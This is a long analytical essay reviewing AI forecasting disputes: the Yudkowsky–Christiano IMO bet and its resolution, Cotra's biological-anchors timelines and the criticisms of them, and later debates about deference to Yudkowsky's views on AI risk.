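Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, not money, and Christiano measured it in bits. A person would gain one bit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. After a gold, someone who had trusted the two equally would put two thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky. A reader objected that this was far too strong a reaction to one contest that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to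 change one's view much.

The bet also had little to do with takeoff, since an AI could win gold early whether takeoff was slow or fast. Christiano wrote that a gold medal would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was nearer, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

Another reader believed that most people who worked on deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian opinion. So on the only question where both men gave numbers, Christiano suspected that he disagreed with the people who built the systems. This seems to count against the charge of conformity, though the forecasters on Metaculus were close to his figure.

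On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The statement also said that three former medallists had marked each solution and agreed on the scores. Google announced its own gold two days later, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that its model had the same score and had also failed only on problem 6.

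Christiano had given his criteria for judging the bet in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a credible public announcement, and a company's own marking if it looked defensible, but he would give no partial credit. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. Five complete solutions within the time limits meet that standard, so Yudkowsky won on the gold medal. The two had once used different deadlines, the 2025 contest and the end of 2025, but a gold medal in July met both.

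However, neither company's model solved the hardest problem of 2025, which was problem 6. DeepMind's 2024 system did solve that year's problem 6, though it needed far longer than the contest allows. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's definition the hardest was problem 3, which the system did not solve.

A gold medal depends partly on how hard the fourth and fifth problems are. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The gold therefore showed little new about what AI could do. Christiano had expected this kind of variation in difficulty, which is why he thought AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem.

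In the same comment, Christiano said his first, more extreme figures were a classic case of an expert overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field, since he had competed at the Olympiad himself. He added that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most. But Christiano did not think either was the main reason he lost. He wrote that public progress in mathematics over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Many others had also forecast too little progress. The OpenAI researcher who announced the gold recalled that in 2021 he had forecast that AI would score 30% on MATH, a standard test, by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

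Neither man foresaw how AI would win gold at the IMO. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would succeed in a year with a low cut-off, and he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics. Yudkowsky had been thinking of a new trick for theorem provers. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said its model used only general-purpose techniques and was not built for the Olympiad.

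### Spending, code and AI research

Other forecasts from the 2021 conversations are less tidy than the Olympiad, because the two men rarely attached dates or probabilities to them.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that investment in AI would reach trillions of dollars before takeoff, mostly in hope of future profit, and that revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The writer Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), relayed an analyst's speculation, based on Nvidia's sales, that AI capital spending might be about 2% of US output in 2025, or roughly $600 billion. Kedrosky estimated that spending on AI data centres, as a share of output, was around a fifth of railway spending at its peak and still rising quickly.

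Capital spending is a poor measure of the research and development spending that Christiano forecast, because it leaves out salaries and includes data centres that only serve customers. If the estimate is roughly right, events in 2025 had gone a long way towards the level that Yudkowsky called prohibited but had not reached it.

Christiano did badly on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He predicted that it would lose its large markup and fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky made no prediction of his own, though he said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Christiano had already made a version of this bet with his own savings and lost. Over the previous year, his other semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. Over the following years, Nvidia's revenue and share price grew enormously. Neither measures the markup directly,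 but both are hard to reconcile with his prediction.

Christiano expected "crappy" coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before the end. He guessed that Codex would quickly reach an annual income below $10 million, which would then double every year. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, that gives only $160 million by 2026, and coding assistants have become a far bigger business than that. Yudkowsky said that if he were to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. He did not make the bet, but his remark was closer to what happened than Christiano's figure.

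The forecasts about the assistants' usefulness are harder to score. In 2021 Christiano thought Codex was not yet useful, while Yudkowsky, who had not tried it, had seen people online who thought it was. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly even if income did not, in steps whose size depended on when companies chose to release products. Yudkowsky expected jumps in capability and some outside imitators. Since then companies have released a series of better versions, and there have been many imitators. Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a measure of usefulness, so each could describe that history as matching his forecast.

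Christiano also said that AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of that research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, though he didn't want to be definite until he understood what the description meant. Christiano was forecasting the speed of the whole field, which Yudkowsky doubted anyone could measure. He asked what the vertical axis would be on a graph of it. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, which Yudkowsky thought would be cool to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes present-day self-improvement from Yudkowsky's picture of it and thinks it probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously.

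The commercial success of language models is relevant to the argument about cheetahs. Yudkowsky's model allowed for general intelligence earning little money until it was nearly unstoppable. If today's language models have some general intelligence, then a modest amount of it has already earned a great deal. He could answer that they have none. In 2021 he called language models' abilities shallow, and said he would be only mildly surprised if ten years later AI were a big business without being AGI. That answer is consistent, but it again shows how few outcomes his model ruled out.

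### Self-driving cars and growth

Yudkowsky said in September 2021 that the company that ended the world would be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car for sale. Christiano thought self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use by then. Yudkowsky softened the remark within fifteen minutes. He said that if AI was a big deal in ten years but AGI had not arrived, people could expect to see self-driving cars, because ten years is long enough for approval in many countries. Bensinger later said that Yudkowsky did not *necessarily* expect them before the end.

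Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities. If the remark was about any commercial service, it is out of date. If it was about a car that anyone can buy and send anywhere, the question is still open. Christiano put the chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024 at one in three. If it did, he gave Waymo a two-thirds chance of having reached many cities, and if it did not, a 10% chance of having reached about half of the big American ones. Together these imply about a 29% chance of a broad Waymo service. By the end of 2024 Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver and Waymo's served only a few cities, so neither of the outcomes he had thought less likely happened.

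Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. So far it has, growing about 3% a year since the rebound from the pandemic. This does not favor his view over Christiano's, because Christiano did not expect a departure from the trend by now either. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave only a 25% chance that, before 2045, the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years running and both men would attribute the growth to automation. Slow takeoff as he defined it requires much faster growth, because output must double in four years, and four years at 10% raises it by only 46%.

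He offered this as another bet, and again they had trouble with payment. Christiano could win as soon as the four years were over. Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only if the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four years of growth. Christiano admitted that such a bet was "kind of unsatisfying".

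## December 2021 on: the dispute over biological anchors

Yudkowsky attacked an Open Philanthropy forecast while he and Christiano were still looking for bets. In 2020 the foundation had asked Ajeya Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and her median was about 2050. Yudkowsky thought her method could not predict the date and that her estimate was too late. Until then he had mostly accused an unnamed audience of conformity. Critics could now direct the charge at a single document from the field's largest funder, and anyone could compare its published inputs with later measurements.

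### How the forecast works

Cotra posted her work to a forum in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked for comments. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and then asked when somebody could afford that much computation.

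Cotra started from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that it performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, with 10¹⁵ as a middle value. Cotra assumed that AI would be about ten times less efficient, which gives 10¹⁶. Scott Alexander explains the next steps in *Biological Anchors*, a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A neural network that used 10¹⁶ operations a second would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. The computation needed to train it depends on the effective horizon, roughly how long the system has to act before it can find out whether it did well. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may need ten years. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplied the computation by a thousand.

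She also tried three cruder comparisons. The first counts the operations a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ over very roughly 10⁹ seconds. The second estimates the operations performed over evolution by multiplying the time that animals with neurons have existed (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number alive at any moment (10²⁰, nearly all of them tiny worms) and by 10⁵ operations a second for each animal. The third treats the human genome as if it were the network's parameters.

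| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human upbringing | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Genome-sized network | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

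Cotra used three trends to turn these amounts into dates. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and she expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years.

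The anchor with the largest weight is 10³³ operations, which would have cost $10 quadrillion in 2020. If the price of computation and the amount needed both halve every two and a half years, the cost halves every fifteen months. By 2040 it has halved sixteen times, to about $150 billion. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion by 2040, so in this simplified version somebody can first afford the training run in about 2040.

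Cotra's overall median was later because she spread each estimate over a wide range, gave some weight to much more demanding anchors and assumed that nobody would spend more than about 1% of national output. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The example also shows that an error in the anchor matters less than an error in the rates at which cost falls and spending rises. If the anchor is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only about two and a half years, because those rates are so high, whereas an error in one of the rates compounds every year.

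### When and how fast

A timeline is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how long takeoff lasts. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster, which would raise it from 3% a year to about 30%. Whether someone expects this in 2030 or around 2050, they could think that growth will first spend several years at 10% and then 20%, or that it will jump from 3% to 30% within a month.

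The two disputes still affected each other, partly because an early date leaves less time for a slow takeoff, as Kokotajlo had argued against Christiano.

Cotra and Christiano also relied on a similar assumption. Cotra's method works only if AI improves fairly predictably as people use more computation. Christiano's continuity view requires each system to be nearly as useful as the slightly more expensive one that follows it. If AGI depends on an insight that nobody has had yet, her dates mean little and his argument is weaker. Christiano had helped Cotra with the report, so the two forecasts were not independent evidence.

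### Moravec, watts and thirty years

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes his case through imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

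Cotra's defenders could say that Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a brain and had left out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought this missed the deeper mistake. He argued that when AGI arrives depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation AGI would take at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. On this argument, Moravec was right about the hardware but had no basis for his date, and replacing one biological quantity with another would not help.

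Yudkowsky also drew a comparison with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use electricity too differently for the comparison to be useful. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it.

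He also objected to how Cotra modeled algorithmic progress. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He thought this was plainly false, because before deep learning nobody knew how to turn much more computation into much better results. He expected the next important method to change how AI uses computation, which a steady rate of improvement would not capture.

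Several commenters doubted that Moravec had made the failed prediction. Gwern wrote that Moravec had forecast only when hardware matching the brain would become cheap. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998, as ten more years passed. Christiano called this uncharitable and thought Yudkowsky had probably misread Moravec. He understood Moravec to expect transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Kokotajlo skimmed the 1988 book and found that Moravec expected a personal computer to match the brain in 40 years, and machines to surpass people in every important way within 50. On that reading, the forecast is still open. The essay's main precedent is therefore weaker than it looks, although the argument about the three factors does not depend on it.

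Yudkowsky then cited a saying he credits to Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report fit the pattern, with a median of about 2050. The analyst Matthew Barnett plotted past forecasts against this rule, and a standard regression did not fit it well. When he removed every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called "super arbitrary", the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Forecasters do seem to favour dates a few decades away. But AI could really have been about thirty years off in 2020, in which case a good method would also have given that answer.

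One way to tell whether a forecast comes from habit is to run its method as though it were an earlier year. A habit would always give a date thirty years ahead, so a forecast made in 2000 would point to 2030. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy object that Cotra's method, applied to earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. He dismisses this, saying that people always make such claims. The objection deserved a better answer, although a forecaster who designs a method in 2020 already knows how the earlier trends continued.

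Near the end, the imaginary Open Philanthropy makes a stronger objection, that if the estimate contains no information about the date, Yudkowsky cannot also know that the estimated date is too late. He admits there is "some justice" in this, but replies that the method is worthless on its own terms and that his own view of AI, which he does not set out as a forecast, happens to imply earlier dates. Unlike Cotra, who gave numbers readers could check, he gives no median year. He fears that any number he put into words would be worse than his intuition, though he accepts that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050.

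### Humbali and peer pressure

Another character, Chris Humbali, argues for humility, saying that Yudkowsky might be wrong and so should be less certain, which Humbali takes to mean expecting later dates. If Yudkowsky is wrong, Humbali adds, the world will look more like Open Philanthropy's forecasts, including an economy that doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This is Christiano's test for slow takeoff and the essay's most direct link between timelines and takeoff.

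Yudkowsky replies with an extreme example, in which someone is so uncertain that their median forecast for AGI is 50,000 years away. Spread evenly over time, that forecast gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, and Humbali has to agree that this sounds absurdly confident. Being less sure of a date is not by itself a reason to move it earlier or later, unless you also have a reason to think your error lies in one direction.

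Humbali then reveals that the starting point he regards as sensible is his own view, or that of the people he spends time with, who "exert a sort of unspoken peer pressure" on him. He has already moved his estimate towards those of people with slightly higher status, whom he calls credible. This is modest epistemology as Yudkowsky had described it in 2017, with the peer group now visible. In a better version of Humbali's argument, other people's estimates count as evidence if those people are competent and reached their views separately. Yudkowsky rejects that as well, because he does not regard the people in question as his peers on this subject.

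At the end, the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether Yudkowsky is claiming that it argues like Humbali. He says no, and that he wrote the passage because an effective altruist he had recently met seemed offended that he did not move his views towards Open Philanthropy's. He adds that Open Philanthropy itself had mostly kept to the substance of the question, and calls this "a more proper and dignified stance" than his own.

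He made two other remarks about psychology, both more directly about the report. He joked that Cotra's adjustable inputs had let her reach the "psychologically overdetermined" figure of thirty years, which he thought sounded reasonable to forecasters and which they had tended to choose since the 1980s. He also predicted that readers would give the report's conclusion more authority than it deserved because the report was long and careful and had many alternative calculations. He did not claim that Cotra had picked her date to please her colleagues, or that her employer had wanted a late one.

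Some people did treat Cotra's report as the standard view, though a forecast can also serve as a reference point for explaining disagreement. In a public question session with her, one reader said that whenever people asked for his timelines, he answered that they were like hers, "except...". He also raised the idea of persuading everyone to move from a median of 2050 to 2032, which he thought was obviously unlikely to happen.

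### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied within the month. He called biological anchors the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, which implies that some of his other inputs were based on trust in other people. His main complaint was that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions that Cotra had not made.

Cotra had not assumed that modern deep learning would lead to AGI. She had argued that once the expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will take either that route or a cheaper one. A new method that uses far less computation would bring the date forward, so her estimate would be a rough upper limit. Yudkowsky had answered this in one passage, doubting that the expensive route would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky disagreed and thought something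 not too different from GPT was a strong contender for AGI, given decades of further work and enough computation.

Karnofsky was right about what Cotra had written, but she did not present 2052 as an upper limit. She thought some considerations made her estimate too late and others too early, and she treated it as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky added that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tended to move their dates later for general "burden of proof" reasons. This is the clearest evidence of a deliberate lean towards later dates, and that lean did not come from the biological calculations. Caution about extraordinary claims can be reasonable, but it can also let ordinary opinion influence a forecast.

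One reader pointed out that the burden of proof is different when people have to decide what to do. If AI may come soon, waiting for stronger evidence could leave everyone unprepared. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acted as though only 10 to 15 years remained, although his median estimate at the time was about 40 years.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the comparison with Moravec. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere near and not worth thinking about, so Karnofsky found Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressively good. It would look even better to someone with Yudkowsky's shorter timelines. As for Platt's rule, Karnofsky knew several people who had read the same report and had medians of 15 years or less.

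Alexander quotes his answer to the energy argument, which is that power use would be worth studying if AI had reliably improved as it used more power, and if it had begun to recognise images and speech just as its power use approached the brain's. This had happened with computation but not with power. That record is a fair reason to watch computation, but it doesn't show that AI needs as much of it as a brain does.

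Karnofsky did not defend Humbali either. He wrote that if someone expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors, the report gave them no positive reason to change their mind.

### Hardware, algorithms and Alexander's verdict

The highest-rated comment under Yudkowsky's essay came from Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both MIRI and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the computation available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and that several ways of dividing the credit for progress gave more of it to hardware. More computation had also helped researchers find better algorithms, because they could run more experiments. Shulman concluded that forecasters should model computation most carefully, without ignoring other factors.

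Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked how this could be true when no reasonable amount of hardware would let an old chess-style search program match AlphaGo, or let a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps, beyond which it helps very little. On this view, new algorithms mainly let people keep using more hardware.

Christiano reported that, with modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the computation the actual winner used. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computation, which makes hardware look more important. But the algorithms of 1995 could hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware, which makes software look decisive. Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different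 things. The second supports Yudkowsky's claim that old methods cannot simply be scaled up. Neither shows that the combined progress is too irregular to forecast, as he needed to show.

Shulman thought that the rapid growth of spending on computation was a reason to put more probability on transformative AI arriving in the next decade or so.

Alexander reviewed the dispute in February 2022 and found two of Yudkowsky's points persuasive, that biological quantities may be the wrong thing to measure and that sudden changes of method may matter more than steady improvement. He illustrated the first with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts spaceships once ships are as large as the Moon. Alexander got 2052 by choosing his numbers freely. But he also found Shulman's argument persuasive, along with a table in which Christiano had compared natural and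 human designs and found that the natural ones were usually better by no more than a few orders of magnitude.

Alexander then recalculated Cotra's estimate with different weights, a tenth of her maximum spending, lower economic growth, faster algorithmic improvement, and a slower fall in hardware prices. The median moved only to about 2065, which made the estimate look more robust than it was, because some of his changes pushed the date earlier and others pushed it later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the same method and concludes that modest changes to its inputs can move the date by decades.

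Alexander was uneasy that so many forecasts fell near 2050. Forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 2052, and a survey of AI experts had given 2062. Several good methods might agree because they were all correct, or because the forecasters had read one another or felt drawn to the same sort of date. Alexander noted that people on Metaculus could have read Cotra's report. He gave the report some weight, but it hardly changed his view because it matched what he already believed. He wrote that this belief came mainly from Metaculus and the survey, adjusted slightly towards the views of smart people he trusted. His unusually frank account of deferring to others shows how a median could become widely accepted without many people working it out for themselves.

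### Cotra's revision and the wrong parameter

In 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She said the forecast of 2050 had been close to her overall view at the time because nothing else she considered counted strongly against it. Her new median was about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She also said that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine learning community.

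In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include the effect of AI and growing budgets on research itself, which moved the median to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Alexander used that comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), where he asked why a report that had been right about so much had produced a date he no longer found plausible.

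He gave Cotra credit for expecting AI to improve mainly through computation, and for roughly predicting the growth in spending and the fall in prices. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also cites the effective horizon from her work as a precursor to its measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. The anchors mattered less than critics had expected. Alexander reports that the result barely changes if one keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

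Cotra's largest error was in algorithms. She had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measurements showed about 200%, a threefold improvement. Computation had also grown somewhat faster than expected, so effective computation had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that annual gap, measured in doublings. If both rates held for five years, effective computation would grow about 230 times more than expected. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

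Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on a broad one. Later research found instead that algorithms were improving much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier than on the image task, which was easy by then.

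The simplified example from 2020 shows how much each step contributed, if everything else stays the same:

| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | When somebody can afford 10³³ operations |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | about 2040 |
| 16 months (the study she used) | about 2036 |
| 7.6 months (a threefold gain each year) | about 2030 |

About four of the ten years' difference come from Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than the study found, and the other six come from her relying on the study.

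Yudkowsky's argument also had a mixed record. Alexander thinks the change of method Yudkowsky expected has not happened, though from 2024 developers got better results by letting models use more computation while answering. AI did not stall soon after GPT-3. But Yudkowsky had also argued that the date would be earlier than 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better, and Alexander credits him with that reasoning.

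In 2026 Cotra herself said that she had underestimated AI capabilities.

### Social pressure or one bad number

In a comment under Alexander's 2026 essay, one reader offered a different explanation, that "social pressures and vibes" had perhaps more or less fixed the answer before Cotra calculated it. In the reader's view, if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input until the date sounded reasonable. The reader attributed this to ordinary motivated thinking, not dishonesty. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra and Carlsmith, who had published a low estimate of the risk from AI, both later revised their numbers in the direction that opinion around them was moving.

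Someone, evidently Alexander, replied that he had taken this possibility seriously but believed it less after looking closely. He said the image recognition study was the only usable one he knew of from the time, so Cotra had little choice about that input. He thought her date would still have been much too late even if she had assumed faster progress than the study found. The table above supports this claim for modest adjustments.

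The first reader answered that Cotra had found other ways to shorten her forecast in 2022. She listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so the model could have produced an earlier date all along. Another forecaster recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to a value that seemed more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. This shows that the model could produce very different dates, but not that Cotra chose her inputs to produce a particular one.

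She assumed slower progress in algorithms than her source reported, which made the date later. But she also assumed that hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years, although they had recently taken three to four years, and this made the date about two years earlier in the simplified example. Alexander thought in 2022 that her assumptions about spending were too generous. Someone who only wanted a late date would probably have chosen differently, but someone aiming for a date near 2050 might push one input up and another down, so this doesn't rule out the reader's theory.

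It is also hard to say which group she would have been conforming to. Yudkowsky and some people around him expected AI sooner than she did, the surveyed experts expected it later, and most of the public hardly expected it at all. Karnofsky's burden of proof suggests pressure from outside opinion. The reader had Open Philanthropy in mind and thought several of its reports shared the problem.

Cotra's 2022 revision is ambiguous for a similar reason. She wrote that she had changed her mind mostly by thinking and talking to people, rather than because of events. Conversation can spread a good argument or a fashionable opinion, and in both cases people's views shift in the same direction. Her revision came before ChatGPT, as the reader acknowledged, so she was not simply following the large change in public opinion that came after it.

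The late date is therefore weak evidence of conformity. A single poor estimate, for which Cotra gave her source and her doubts, explains most of the lateness without social pressure. Calling the date late also relies partly on current opinion, since transformative AI has not arrived and Alexander says 2030 matches "the current vibes". The evidence that her rate of algorithmic progress was wrong is stronger because it comes from measurement.

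The reader admitted that the social explanation is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify", but comparing drafts of the report could help test it. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* records that David Roodman reviewed a version in April 2020, five months before the report's release, and Cotra wrote in September that many inputs were still unsettled. If the median stayed roughly the same across drafts while the inputs changed a great deal, that would be evidence that she had the answer first, whereas a median that moved freely with the inputs would be evidence against it.

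Even if Cotra's 2050 estimate were proven biased, that would not show that researchers had accepted slow takeoff through conformity. The measurements that undermine her estimate also show that AI has so far improved fairly steadily as effective computation has grown, which supports the assumption she shared with Christiano. But they also help Yudkowsky's side, because the faster effective computation grows, the less time remains for the world economy to double over four years before it doubles in one.

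## From 2022 on: counter-charges of deference to Yudkowsky, and attempts to measure deference

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could hope at best to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who had doubted the classic arguments for AI risk since 2018, thought the essay frightened people largely because of who had written it. Two months later he argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

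Yudkowsky had complained that people accepted the gradual view because it was comforting and nobody argued with them. Garfinkel made a similar complaint about pessimism. He worried most about newcomers, who might defer to Yudkowsky directly or through "deference cascades", in which people take their view from someone who is also deferring. He added that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him and has often warned against it.

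As evidence, Garfinkel later pointed out that the April essay contained no substantial new arguments but still caused a big reaction. He could not imagine it having nearly that effect if someone else had written it. This is better evidence of deference than anything Yudkowsky had offered about slow takeoff, because it separates the author's standing from the arguments. But nobody measured readers' estimates before and after the essay. Some may have kept the same estimate and been upset that a man who had worked on the problem for twenty years sounded as if he had given up.

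### The forecasts Garfinkel cited

Most of Garfinkel's post is a list of earlier claims by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident.

| When | What Yudkowsky expected or claimed | What weakens the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and by default wipe out humanity | He was about 20 |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | He later disowned everything he wrote before 2003 |
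| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would find some deep insights and build an AI that soon took over | It could still happen |
| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI risk were close to decisive, and the chance of catastrophe was around 50% | It counts only if Garfinkel's criticisms of those arguments are right |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice gave strong reason to expect dangerous AI | Replies made Garfinkel think he might have misread the argument |

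Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked. He had come across the old forecasts while reading early papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and he chose the ones that came to mind first. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. He put the chance that he would have to correct something at about 50%.

Only the 2008 forecast is directly about takeoff. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had thought it at least plausible for the economy to grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) in little more than a week. His footnote describes Yudkowsky's view more fairly than his main text does. Hanson had proposed the number, and Yudkowsky had answered that it didn't sound right except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by a hundredfold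 to millionfold improvement on the way to nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought this was still extreme enough to need very strong reasons, and that the reasons given in the debate were weak. One was that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepted that this might mean people could write, in about ten million lines of code, a system able to learn anything a human can, but it doesn't show how much computation the system would need.

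He also complained that Yudkowsky had never, as far as he knew, publicly taken this record into account. That was not quite right about the 2008 debate, since Yudkowsky had admitted in his 2021 conversation with Ngo that deep learning had gone a long way without the self-improvement he had focused on. Bensinger has since gone further on MIRI's behalf, writing that MIRI had once thought more computation without deep new insights was unlikely to be the key to progress, and that this had turned out to be false.

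Garfinkel's argument about takeoff depends partly on the shift in opinion that Yudkowsky was complaining about. In later reflections under the same post, Garfinkel wrote that it had been unreasonable in the 2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because the people who predicted one had not dealt with the possible counterarguments. As partial evidence, he noted that a number of people became more sympathetic to slow takeoff after others published such counterarguments. Their change of mind suggests that the old case had gaps if the counterarguments persuaded them, but it suggests very little if they went along because Christiano was well respected.

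### Ngo and Shah on whom to defer to

Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel's post was far too strong. In 2021 he had asked Yudkowsky why others should accept insights they could not check, but now he wrote that most effective altruists should give Yudkowsky's views more weight, because Yudkowsky was one of the very few people who come up with important new ideas. He argued that anyone who does original work in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided big claims. He thought that if people judge by records alone, they will favour quiet thinkers who report a blend of everyone's opinions, and will end up "deferring to people who are deferring to people".

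Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he considered this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Like Garfinkel, he treated a change in opinion as a sign of who had been right, but the two had different changes in mind. Effective altruists had moved towards Yudkowsky on whether AI is dangerous and, apparently, away from him on how suddenly it would arrive. Anyone who attributes one of these changes to deference needs a reason not to attribute the other to deference as well.

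Ngo and Rohin Shah then argued about whether the amount of deference matters in practice. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought people could correct for that. In his example, a project succeeds only if a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and everyone else thinks is 10% likely. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives him 30% of the weight estimates the probability at 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. The project looks twice as good as it would to a funder who ignored him, which is a small difference by the standards of charity.

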